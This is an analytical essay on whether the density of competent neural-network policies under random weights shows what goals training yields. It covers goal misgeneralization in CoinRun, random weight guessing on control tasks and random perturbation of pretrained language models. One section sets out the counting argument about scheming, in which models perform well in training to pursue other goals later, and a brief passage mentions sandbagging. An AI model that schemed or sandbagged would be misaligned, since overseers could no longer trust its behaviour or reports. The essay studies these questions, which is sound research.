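# What the abundance of competent policies says about the goals that training produces

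## The inference from competent policies to learned goals

In reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to act by trial and error, and a numerical reward measures how well it does. The reward steers training but does not always determine what goal the trained network will pursue. The video game CoinRun shows why. The player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10 points and ended the level, and no other action gave any reward.

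A network that scores well on these levels may have learned to reach the coin, but it may equally have learned to go right, since going right always leads to the coin, or to head for the wall. All three habits earn the same reward on every training level, so the training score doesn't show which one the network learned. Changing the game, for example by placing the coin halfway along, can reveal the difference. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the network generally ignored it and ran on to the end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a goal like "go right" a "proxy goal", meaning one that leads to much the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations but to radically different behaviour in some new ones.

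Experimenters have found that networks with randomly drawn weights sometimes solve a task with no training, and that random changes to a large pretrained model often improve it. Separately, some arguments about the risks of AI use the number of goals that would fit good performance in training to draw conclusions about how likely a misaligned goal is, meaning one that the designers did not intend. These two lines of work can be combined into an argument with several steps, which need different kinds of evidence. If competent networks are common, and competence is compatible with many goals, then perhaps training selects a goal more or less at random, and the goals shared by the most networks are the usual result.

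### The basic terms

A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In CoinRun, the observation is the picture on the screen, and the action is a move such as a jump or a step to the right. A neural network computes the rule. Its *weights*, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine which rule it computes, and training changes them a little at a time. *Parameter space* is the set of all possible settings of the weights. It has one dimension per weight, and each setting is a single point in it.

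One can also skip training and draw the weights at random from a probability distribution, called the *sampling distribution*. A common choice is to draw each weight independently from a bell curve centred on zero. The *volume* of a set of weight settings is the probability that a draw lands in that set, and the *competence volume* is the volume of all settings that reach a stated score. If two draws in a million (an invented figure) gave a network that reliably got through CoinRun levels, the competence volume would be two millionths.

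Volume in this sense always depends on the distribution. Ordinary geometric volume doesn't, but Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found sets of equivalent weight settings for which it was infinite. If a weight attaches to a pixel that is blank in every test image, its value doesn't affect behaviour on those images, so the set extends infinitely in that direction. Measuring volume as a probability avoids this, because a probability cannot exceed one, but a number measured under one distribution need not carry over to another. For example, a bell curve centred on zero and one centred on a trained model's weights cover very different networks.

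The *learned goal* of a trained policy is what its behaviour shows it pursuing when goals that fit the training task equally well would lead to different actions. For the CoinRun network, this is what it pursues after someone moves the coin. Many writers instead use *mesa-objective*, a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). That paper uses the term more narrowly, for an objective that a network actively uses in an internal search over possible outputs or plans. It uses *behavioural objective* for what the behaviour appears to optimise. The two can differ, and moving the coin reveals only the behavioural objective. A goal's *goal volume* is the volume of the competent weight settings that pursue it.

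*Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the *parameter-function map* as the map from each weight setting to the input-output function that the network computes with those weights. For a CoinRun network, this function specifies which move the network makes for each possible picture. The map is many-to-one. For example, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but none of the moves.

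### Four steps

With these terms, the inference from competent policies to learned goals comes apart as follows:

1. Competent policies fill a measurable share of parameter space.
2. Many different goals are compatible with competence.
3. The competent share divides among those goals in some proportion.
4. Training yields each goal with roughly that frequency.

Let μ be the sampling distribution, C the set of competent weight settings, and G the subset of C whose networks pursue some goal g. Step 1 concerns μ(C). Step 3 concerns the ratio μ(G)/μ(C), which is the probability that a randomly drawn network pursues g, given that it is competent. Step 4 equates that ratio, at least approximately, with the probability that a training run ends in a network that pursues g.

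Evidence for step 1 comes from drawing network weights at random and counting how many of the networks succeed. *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu, 2020) did this for CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Over 3% of the random networks of the simplest kind solved it without any training. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) instead makes random changes to the weights of language models that have already been through their general training, and measures the probability that such a change raises the model's score on a task by at least a given margin. Both experiments record scores but don't sort the successful networks by the goal they would pursue if the task stopped distinguishing between goals. This kind of random sampling is therefore direct evidence for step 1 but not for the other steps, and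 it gives the denominator of the ratio above but not the numerator.

Step 2 needs only examples, which are easy to find. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" produce the same behaviour until the agent meets a blue door. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) built a real case in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made each agent choose between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. The training runs differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the particular mazes. When the line was green, some agents chose the gem and others the line, and most of them still navigated as well as before.

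Step 3 is harder to test. The direct test would be to draw random weights until many competent policies turned up, move the coin for each one, and count where they went. A count over trained agents, like the one Ramanauskas and Şimşek made, measures the combined outcome of steps 3 and 4, because its frequencies reflect both the volumes and any bias the training method adds. Separating the two steps would also require the goal volumes from random draws, for the same network and task.

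The experiments relevant to step 4 compare trained networks with randomly drawn networks that fit the same data. The usual training method is gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces error. The crudest alternative, *guess and check*, is to draw weights at random until a network fits the training data. The *volume hypothesis* holds that trained networks do well on new data mainly because solutions that generalise well fill most of the low-error volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes this as the idea that gradient descent's chance of reaching a solution with a given test loss (error on examples held back from training) is similar to the chance of getting such a solution with randomly chosen weights. Step 4 makes the same claim about learned goals instead of test loss.

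The evidence on the volume hypothesis is mixed. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two earlier sets of experiments that reached opposite conclusions, one with very small training sets and one with large ones. The paper's own results, on image classifiers, suggest that the amount of data accounts for much of the disagreement, since the advantage of gradient learning over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. These results measure accuracy on new images, not which goals a network pursues. A training method could closely match random sampling in accuracy but differ in which of two equally rewarded goals its networks pursue, so the inference from accuracy to goals needs separate support.

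### The counting argument

The inference matters because a prominent worry about advanced AI rests on an argument of the same form. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives a *counting argument* about scheming, which means performing well in training as a means to a different goal pursued later. A model that does well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as valuing the gold coins that earn it reward. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, as long as scoring well now is a sensible way to get them later. In that sense, "more" schemers than non-schemers would do well in training, so, other things equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith notes that the most natural reading of this conclusion assumes that training selects among individual models as a uniform random draw would, which is a version of step 4. Carlsmith is unsure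 that this is a good approximation and gives more weight to a looser form of the argument. Other writers reject both forms.

### Goals, functions and weight settings

The word "more" in such an argument can refer to three different things, and they can give very different answers.

When one counts goals, the fraction that is unintended depends on how the goals are listed. For CoinRun the list might be "reach the coin", "go right" and "go to the wall", in which case two goals out of three are unintended. If "go right" is split into "go as far right as possible" and "go to the right-hand edge of the level", three out of four are unintended, although the networks are the same. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that the space of possible goals is not well defined and seems infinite, so the argument needs a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to sets of goals, and "count" is a loose stand-in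 for one.

The number of possible functions is well defined when the inputs and outputs are finite. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) gives the example of a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of possible input-output functions is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has about 430 million digits. A training set of 992 problems fixes only 992 of the outputs, so the number of functions that fit it still has about 430 million digits. Almost none of these functions get even half of the remaining sums right, yet networks trained on this task do generalise to new sums. A uniform draw over functions is therefore a very poor model of what training produces, whether or not one accepts the paper's case against counting arguments.

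One can instead measure weight settings, giving each function a volume equal to the probability that randomly drawn weights compute it. These volumes vary enormously. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated them for a very small network by drawing its weights at random, up to ten billion times, and counting how often each function appeared. The network took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave one yes-or-no output, so there were 128 possible inputs and 2 to the power of 128 possible functions, roughly 3 followed by 38 zeros. Some functions appeared many times, whereas if every function had the same volume, even ten billion draws would almost certainly never repeat one. The curve fitted to the frequencies implies that the most common function accounts for about 1% of all draws, and that the volumes of the most common and rarest functions differ by about 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions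 were all simple, a tendency known as *simplicity bias*. Changing the sampling distribution made little difference, though the distributions they tried were all bell curves or uniform ranges.

The neuron-swapping symmetry cannot explain this unevenness by itself, because it multiplies the number of weight settings for nearly every function by the same factor. Some functions must have far more distinct implementations than others, or implementations that tolerate far larger changes to the weights.

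Many different functions can pursue the same goal. Two CoinRun policies that both head for the coin may jump over the same enemy at different moments, which makes them different functions with the same goal. A goal's volume is the sum of the volumes of all the competent functions that pursue it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand competent functions go for the coin and a million go right. If each coin-seeking function had a million times the volume of each right-going one, "reach the coin" would have a thousand times the volume of "go right", despite having a thousandth as many functions. If the right-going functions had the larger volumes instead, "go right" would lead by even more in volume than it does in number of functions. Which case holds depends on the network's architecture and the sampling distribution, and cannot be determined by listing goals or functions.

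## How often random weights solve a control task

Oller and colleagues estimate a competence volume with a method they call random weight guessing. They applied it to five small simulated control tasks, using three kinds of network. The simplest has no hidden layer, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs that a fixed function squeezes into a limited range. The second has one hidden layer of four neurons, and the third has two such layers. For each kind, they drew 10,000 sets of weights, taking every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. Each network then played 20 episodes, and its average total reward became its score. The weights never changed, and no draw depended on earlier results.

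In CartPole, the network receives four numbers: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. At each time step it pushes the cart left or right, and it earns a point for every step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. A network solves the task if its average score is above 195, which is the threshold used to calculate the 3% success rate of the simplest networks.

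If each draw succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p draws on average, or about 33 draws when p is 3%. The probability of at least one success in N draws is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so 100 draws would include a success about 95% of the time. A sample of 10,000 draws estimates p fairly precisely, with a standard error below 0.2 percentage points when p is 3%.

The other four tasks were harder. In MountainCar, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth until it is fast enough to climb out to a flag. It loses a point for every step this takes, up to 200. In the continuous version, the network chooses how hard to push instead of picking one of three fixed actions, and it earns 100 points for reaching the flag, minus a penalty for using the engine. In Pendulum, the network has to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there, and in Acrobot it has to swing the tip of a two-jointed arm above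 a certain height. The table gives the results for networks with two hidden layers, with and without biases. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum whatever the network observes. The 99.9th percentile is the score that about one network in a thousand exceeds.

| Task | Score that counts as solved | Best network, no biases | 99.9th percentile, no biases | Best network, with biases | 99.9th percentile, with biases |
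|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| MountainCar | −110 | −123.3 | −149.2 | −139.4 | −200.0 |
| Continuous MountainCar | 90 | 96.1 | 73.5 | 74.2 | 0.0 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −635.3 | −939.5 | −813.8 | −969.3 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −76.0 | −81.4 | −73.8 | −81.5 |

On MountainCar, Pendulum and Acrobot, no random network of any kind reached the solved score. The competence volume may still be above zero. If 10,000 draws all fail, then p, the probability that a draw succeeds, is below about three in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

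The solved scores are also demanding, because Oller and colleagues took them from public leader boards. In *Policy Information Capacity*, Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021) ran 23 versions of standard learning algorithms on the same tasks. On MountainCar, the trained networks averaged −143, and the best version averaged −97. The best random network, which had no hidden layer, scored −120. That beat the average trained network and missed the solved score of −110, though it would have met a threshold of −125. On Acrobot, the best random network scored −73, compared with −163 for the average algorithm and −65 for the best, so even the best algorithm missed the solved score. Luck somewhat inflates the best random network's score, since it was the top scorer out of 10,000. Random weights fell far short of the best training only on Pendulum, where they scored −635 against −129.

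### An old test for easy benchmarks

Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio used the same technique two decades earlier in *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing* (1999). They tested it on popular long-term memory tasks, using recurrent networks, which carry information from one step of a sequence to the next. In the "latch" problem, a network must remember its first input until the end of a sequence of 500 to 600 steps. Random guessing solved one version in six tries on average, while published learning methods had needed about 1,600. That version had only three free parameters, and getting their signs right was nearly enough to solve it. Across the experiments, randomly guessed networks that fitted all 100 training sequences also classified at least 99% of new ones correctly.

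They read these successes as a criticism of the benchmarks. If solutions are dense in weight space, finding one is little evidence that a learning algorithm is good. They also thought guessing would be hopeless on realistic tasks, which need either many weights or very precise ones. Oller and colleagues drew the same conclusion about CartPole, which they called trivial. This interpretation seems right, because a high success rate shows that the task requires little of the network and gives no reason to expect the same rate on harder tasks.

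### Dependence on architecture and distribution

On a single task, changing the architecture or the sampling distribution can change the success rate greatly. Schmidhuber and colleagues also tested parity, where the network must decide whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. One architecture with ten hidden neurons took 2,797 guesses on average. When they removed the connection from each hidden neuron to itself, the average fell to 250. The task and the range of the weights stayed the same, but the competence volume was about eleven times as large.

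Biases had a similar effect on continuous MountainCar. About one in a thousand of the two-hidden-layer networks without biases scored above 73.5. Adding biases lowered the 99.9th percentile score to about zero, roughly what a car earns by hardly using its engine, and the best of the 10,000 networks no longer solved the task. The biases add only nine parameters to the network's 28 weights. Oller and colleagues found the pattern surprising and did not explain it. One possible reason is that a random bias tends to push the car steadily in one direction, while the task requires pushing in both.

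They also reported that the shape of the distribution hardly mattered, having tried normal and uniform ones, and that they never needed to tune its scale. For CartPole, scale should not matter, at least for a network with no hidden layer and no biases. Such a network has eight weights, four for each of its two outputs, and it takes the action with the larger output. Only the difference between the outputs affects the choice, so the eight weights reduce to four numbers, the differences between corresponding weights. Multiplying all four by the same positive constant changes none of the network's actions, so whether it succeeds depends only on the direction of the vector they form. A normal distribution makes every direction equally likely. The network's competence volume is therefore the fraction of directions in four-dimensional space that keep the pole up, whatever the width of the distribution.

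This argument fails when the output sets the strength of an action. On ordinary MountainCar, the best network without a hidden layer reached the flag in about 120 steps. On the continuous version, which has the same car and the same two inputs, none of the 10,000 such networks scored above zero. Larger weights would push the car harder in this version, so a wider distribution might well change the result. Schmidhuber and colleagues warned that drawing weights between −0.1 and 0.1 could give quite different results from drawing them between −5 and 5, and drew their own between −100 and 100. Furuta and colleagues pooled draws from 56 combinations of architecture, distribution and biases, and still called dependence on the distribution their method's biggest limitation.

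### Larger networks and searches that adapt

The networks that Oller and colleagues compared had between 2 and 63 weights. The largest CartPole networks without biases had forty, and at least one in a thousand of them earned a perfect score. If each weight separately had to fall in a range that it hits, say, 65% of the time (an invented figure), the success rate would be about 3% with eight weights and about three in a hundred million with forty. Evidently most of the forty weights don't have to meet separate conditions, and the success rate depends instead on how many constraints the task puts on the network as a whole.

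*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested much larger networks, with over four million weights, on 13 Atari video games played from the screen image. It compared a genetic algorithm with random search. The genetic algorithm started with 1,000 random networks, kept the 20 best, made slightly altered copies of those, and repeated this for hundreds of generations. The random search drew every new network from the same starting distribution and kept the best one found. Given about the same amount of play, the genetic algorithm scored higher on all 13 games. The genetic algorithm's results can't be used to measure volume, because each generation searches near the successes of the last.

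The best networks from the random search still outscored DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, on three of the games. One of these was Frostbite, where the player jumps between moving icebergs to build an igloo and earns a large bonus for going inside. One randomly drawn network built the igloo in a run of 17 actions, went straight in, and then did it again on a harder level, scoring 3,620 points. DQN averaged 797 after more than a week of training. The random network's median score over 200 further games was 3,170, so its first result was not just luck.

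The genetic algorithm's first generation gives a rough idea of how common such networks are, because selection had not yet begun. On two games, Skiing and Venture, the best of those 1,000 networks typically beat DQN's final score. This suggests a rate of very roughly one in a thousand, or higher, but DQN was weak on these games and therefore easy to beat. On Asterix, the random search reached 1,197 points, compared with 22,140 for another learning algorithm of the period. The sampling distribution was also chosen carefully. It sets all biases to zero and uses smaller weights for neurons with more inputs, as is common at the start of training. Such and colleagues concluded that many good policies lie in or near the region that distribution samples, which is a narrower claim than saying they are common everywhere.

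The term "random search" can also refer to methods that adapt. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) used it for a method that trained simulated bodies to walk, using policies with no hidden layers. The method starts with every weight at zero and tries pairs of small random changes in opposite directions. It then moves the weights towards the changes that earned more reward, and repeats. Training a humanoid body took about 142,600 episodes. This shows that simple walking policies exist and that following the reward can lead to them, but not how often independently drawn weights would produce one. Oller and colleagues proposed calling such methods "randomized search" to avoid confusion, and regarded them as close relatives of gradient descent.

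Mania and colleagues also found a problem with defining competence by a score. The humanoid earns five points for every timestep on which it has not fallen over, so it can collect nearly 5,000 points by standing still for a whole episode. An earlier study set its threshold for this walking task at 2,500 points, so a competence volume measured at that threshold would include policies that never take a step.

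### Architectures that tolerate random weights

*Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* (Gaier and Ha, 2019) seems at first to provide much stronger evidence that random weights can work. One of its tasks was a harder version of CartPole in which the pole starts hanging down and the network has to swing it up before balancing it. No linear controller can do this. The best network averaged 515 points with its single weight value drawn at random, while a conventional network given the same treatment averaged 7.

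Every connection in the network shared one weight, so a random draw chose one number between −2 and 2, not a separate number for each of the 52 connections. Settings with equal weights form a line in parameter space, and independent draws from a continuous distribution have zero probability of landing exactly on it. When Gaier and Ha drew each weight separately, the same network averaged 57 points, compared with 932 after they tuned the weights individually.

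The architecture was also selected for the task. The search kept a population of 192 wiring patterns over 1,024 generations, tested each pattern with several shared weight values, and bred new patterns from those that scored well with few connections. The wiring therefore came to hold much of the information about how to solve the task that training would normally put into the weights. A competence volume is defined for a fixed architecture, so a success rate measured after searching for a favourable architecture is weak evidence about the volume in an ordinary one. Gaier and Ha had first tried to find architectures that worked when each connection had its own random weight. At one point this seemed to succeed, but a bug in the code had been giving all the connections the same value.

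### Tasks where random weights fail

Training can succeed on a task that random networks almost never solve. In *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026) drew 10,000 random networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, to steer simulated robot arms towards a target. When the arm had one joint and the reward grew as the arm got closer to the target, no network's average reward came near the maximum. Some networks did very well in single episodes, probably because the arm happened to start near the target. When the arm had two joints and was rewarded only for reaching the target, the random networks failed wherever the arm started. A standard learning algorithm still learned all the tasks, but in the hardest case it needed an added technique for learning from failed attempts.

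Measures of difficulty derived from random networks also ranked tasks incorrectly. Furuta and colleagues had proposed two, which estimate how much a network's weights reveal about the reward it will get, or about whether it will act optimally. When Nkhumise and colleagues applied them to the arms, the two-joint arm scored as easier than the one-joint arm on the first measure when both had the gradual reward. The two-joint task scored as easier with the all-or-nothing reward than with the gradual one on the second. Training showed the opposite in both cases. Nkhumise and colleagues point out that random guessing searches a region fixed in advance by the sampling distribution, whereas training moves the search as the network learns. Furuta and colleagues had already found that the average scores of random and trained networks were almost unrelated across standard benchmarks, with a correlation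 of 0.139.

Directly counting the goals that competent random networks pursue requires many such networks. Random sampling produces plenty of them on CartPole, but on tasks like the two-joint arm, 10,000 draws may not produce even one, which makes the count difficult.

### Goals in randomly drawn controllers

Frostbite might be an intermediate case, since building an igloo and then walking into it looks like pursuing a goal. The 200 further games differed only in a random delay at the start, and completing the igloo and earning the bonus went together in all of them, just as reaching the coin and reaching the wall do in CoinRun's training levels. Finding out whether the network pursued the igloo or the bonus would require a version of Frostbite that separated them.

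Behaviour that looks purposeful can also have a simple source. Gaier and Ha's swing-up network swings the pole up, loses it, and tries again until it balances. They traced much of this to two reactions built into the wiring. One pushes the cart towards the middle of the track, and the other pushes it whenever the pole is nearly still. The conflict between these reactions swings the pole up.

An even simpler controller can succeed at CartPole by computing one weighted sum of its four inputs and pushing right if the sum is positive and left if it is negative. Larger networks can implement such rules too. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) had the language model Claude Opus 5.5 write network weights for CartPole and other control tasks, with no training, and every resulting network implemented a known textbook controller.

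One could equally well describe the CartPole controller as wanting to keep the pole upright or as wanting to keep its weighted sum near zero, but neither description predicts anything that the formula doesn't. The controller has no mesa-objective in the strict sense of Hubinger and colleagues, because it doesn't search. In principle, one could test its behaviour by setting up a situation where keeping the pole upright conflicts with keeping the cart centred, and watching which one it gives up. But the relative sizes of the four numbers in the sum would explain the outcome without any reference to a goal.

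## Random changes to the weights of pretrained models

Random guessing rarely produces a competent network on tasks much harder than CartPole when the sampling distribution is centred on zero. Gan and Isola made it work for language models by centring the distribution on the weights of a model that had already been through pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. They made each altered copy by adding a small random number to every weight. Many of the copies scored higher than the original on tasks such as school mathematics. These copies can do far more than any random CartPole controller, but most of their ability comes from the original model.

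### Solution density

Let θ be the pretrained weights and s the score on some task. Let ε be a list of random numbers, one per weight, each drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Gan and Isola define the *solution density* at margin m as

δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ],

which is the probability that a random change raises the score by at least m. This is a volume, measured under a bell curve around θ. It differs from a competence volume because the threshold moves with the original model. If that model already solves 80% of the problems, a copy that solves 81% counts as a success at a margin of one point, although θ accounts for nearly all of what it can do.

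The main measurements used σ = 0.005 and open Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Gan and Isola made 500 random copies of each model and counted how many did at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the share rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. The share of copies that beat the original by a given margin, such as 5%, also grew with model size. Gan and Isola describe a large pretrained model as sitting in a "thicket" of "task experts".

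If the noise changed which problems a model got right without making it better or worse on average, about half of the copies would still match or beat the original by luck. The share of about 60% at zero margin is only a little higher than that. More strikingly, the same noise almost always harmed the smallest model, so some of the rise in density may reflect larger models tolerating noise better.

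The density also depends on σ. With smaller changes (σ from 0.001 to 0.003), Gan and Isola did improve the smallest model on GSM8K, from 39.9% to 54.1%, by combining the answers of many copies. In a space with this many dimensions, nearly every draw lands at about the same distance from θ, roughly σ times the square root of the number of weights. The density is therefore roughly the share of directions that help at that distance, and it can be very different at another distance.

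### RandOpt and the vote

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt, which works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the model, each with its own random change to the weights.
2. Score every copy on a small set of training problems, and keep the best K.
3. For each new problem, let the K copies answer and take the most common answer.

Their main runs tested 5,000 copies on 200 training problems and kept the best 50. No copy builds on another, so all of them can run at the same time. They compared RandOpt, using the same training compute for every method, with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods for language models, and with evolution strategies, which repeatedly move the weights towards the random changes that scored well. The table gives some of the accuracies in per cent. It includes MBPP, a set of short programming problems, which is one of the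 tests where RandOpt clearly lost. OLMo is another family of open models.

| Model | Task | Original | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt | Evolution strategies with a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Countdown | 6.7 | 27.0 | 27.5 | 44.2 | 52.7 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | GSM8K | 58.8 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 71.7 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 | 75.6 |
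| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B, pretrained only | MBPP | 29.1 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 61.8 | 40.5 | 56.8 |

RandOpt matched or beat the other methods in most settings. But it used a vote over 50 answers to each question, while PPO, GRPO and plain evolution strategies used a single answer. When Gan and Isola added voting to those three methods, all of them reached about 79% on Countdown with the OLMo model, which closed much of the gap.

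Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, ran RandOpt independently with 1,000 copies and 200 selection problems. Their results separate the best single copy from the vote:

| Model size and task | Original | Best single copy | Vote of the best 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, Countdown | 12.2 | 14.6 | 36.0 |
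| 3 billion, Countdown | 15.5 | 18.9 | 50.1 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 61.5 | 66.1 | 72.4 |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 41.0 | 39.8 | 53.6 |

On Countdown, the vote supplied roughly nine tenths of the improvement. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the best single copy did slightly worse than the original model. A vote can do much better than the individual copies when their wrong answers differ and their right answers agree. A claim about volume, however, depends on how the single copies perform, because each random draw gives one setting of the weights, or one point in parameter space, while the vote combines 20.

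Gan and Isola showed that a single model can learn most of the committee's ability. They trained the 1.5-billion-weight model on the committee's answers, and it reached 74.9% on GSM8K, compared with 76.4% for the committee. Because this training used gradient descent, the result doesn't show how often random draws reach the same level.

### Attempts to reproduce the result without changing weights

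If the gains come mostly from varied answers and a vote, other sources of variety should work too. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. They reproduced the gains with the original code, then tried a method that leaves the weights unchanged. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score and picks the highest. For each copy of the model, they added a fixed random bonus or penalty to every token's score, and otherwise followed the RandOpt procedure. With the same number of copies, the two methods did not differ significantly on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. The token version was significantly better on three and significantly worse on three.

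An even simpler baseline also did well on OLMo, the strongest model they tested. They had the unaltered model answer each Countdown problem 50 times, with the usual randomness in its choice of words, and took a vote. This scored 92.0%, against 91.8% for RandOpt. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for a baseline of this type, so their comparison probably overstated the advantage of random weight changes. Selection did matter on weaker models. The 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model scored 24.9% on Countdown with voting alone and 33.2% with RandOpt.

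Dufour and colleagues also tested individual copies of the OLMo model on Countdown problems that had not been used for selection. The original scored 67.7%, random copies averaged 69.4%, and the selected copies averaged 69.7%. This supports part of the density claim, because an ordinary random change helped a little. But choosing the best of thousands added almost nothing. The top copy had gained 11 points on the selection problems but gained only 2.4 on the new ones. Most of its lead was luck, which has a large effect when the best of thousands of copies is chosen using only 200 problems.

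Cendra and colleagues found a similar limit on GSM8K. They ranked 200 altered models by selection score and tested them all on new problems. In the lower three quarters of the ranking, models with higher selection scores also did better on the new problems. Near the top, selection scores rose another eight points, but scores on the new problems stayed flat. Some of the differences between altered models are therefore real, but a small selection set can't reliably pick out the best.

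Much better single models exist nearby. One search by Cendra and colleagues, which used earlier results to choose where to look next, found a model that solved 34.5% of Countdown problems, compared with 15.5% for the original. RandOpt never found one as good, and later searches did not find that region again, even with the same set of directions. Lžičař argues in *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes* (2026) that good models can be hard to find even when they are densely packed. Lžičař searched for improvements to a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown, using only combinations of a few random directions. Across four test windows, this restricted search beat the best model from an unrestricted search twice and lost to it twice. Using the test answers to pick the winners gave better results, but that isn't possible in practice.

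Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure in weight space, and their case is stronger against RandOpt than against the density measurements. Part of their case relies on a linear approximation, in which a small change to the weights acts like a small shift in the token scores. For changes of scale 0.001, the approximation reproduced about 90% of the cases in which the model switched to a different token. At 0.004 it reproduced 47%, and at 0.006 it reproduced 25%. Gan and Isola measured density at 0.005, where the approximation evidently misses much of the effect of changing the weights. Dufour and colleagues also tested no models larger than 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola found the highest densities at 32 billion.

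### What a higher score consists of

In this work an "expert" is any altered model that scores well on a benchmark, and a score can rise for several reasons. Gan and Isola examined the reasons for a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on GSM8K, where RandOpt reached 86.7%. For 19.0 points of that score, the original model had already found the right number but had written it in a form the answer checker rejected. Another 12.3 points came from problems the original had got wrong. RandOpt lost 0.7 points on problems the original had answered correctly.

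About three fifths of the gain therefore came from format, though the exact split depends on the checker. Subtracting the gains implies that the original model scored about 56% in this analysis, but it scored 79.8% in the main comparison with PPO and GRPO, presumably because the checker there was more lenient. Much of GRPO's improvement also came from format, so the effect isn't specific to random search.

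A higher score on the chemistry task can require little expertise. The task is to assign a reaction to one of ten classes, and a program that always names the most common class gets 31.9%. In the replication by Dufour and colleagues, RandOpt raised the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model from 6.3% to that same score. Similarly, when Gan and Isola scored an image generator's pictures by how blue they were, some random changes did very well because they made everything bluish.

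They also considered sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability on purpose or because training suppressed a skill. Random noise can disrupt sandbagging and raise the score. They thought this unlikely to explain their results, mainly because RandOpt also improved an OLMo model whose training data and methods are public and include no deliberate sandbagging.

### Specialists or noise

Gan and Isola argue that the altered models are specialists, each good at some tasks and worse at others. To measure this, they rank 500 altered models on each of seven tasks and calculate *spectral discordance*, which is one minus the average correlation between the rankings for each pair of tasks. It is zero if the rankings are identical and one if they are unrelated on average. With seven tasks, the maximum is 7/6, which occurs when the average correlation is as negative as possible. Spectral discordance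 rose steadily with model size.

Specialists would produce unrelated rankings across tasks, but so would noise in the test scores. If the altered models were all equally good and differed only by luck on each test, a model's rank in chemistry would not predict its rank in arithmetic, and the discordance would be close to one. Larger models' greater tolerance of weight changes could also explain part of the trend with size. A change that damages a small model probably lowers its scores on every task, which makes the rankings agree. When a large model tolerates the change, luck has more influence on its rank.

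A better test would check whether an altered model that ranks highly on half of the chemistry problems also ranks highly on the other half. The GSM8K ranking by Cendra and colleagues is a test of this kind for one task, and it showed real differences below the top. Some specialisation in ability is therefore plausible, but a model that is unusually good at arithmetic and poor at chemistry could have the same goal as one with the opposite strengths.

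### Wide regions and shared shifts

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, propose that a pretrained model already has many abilities it doesn't normally use, and that adapting it mostly switches one of them on. This would explain why random changes work at all. Their evidence comes from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. They trained one list of numbers per layer and added it to the hidden states in the same way for every input. Across 18 language models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method with roughly a hundred times as many trainable numbers, reached 74.5%.

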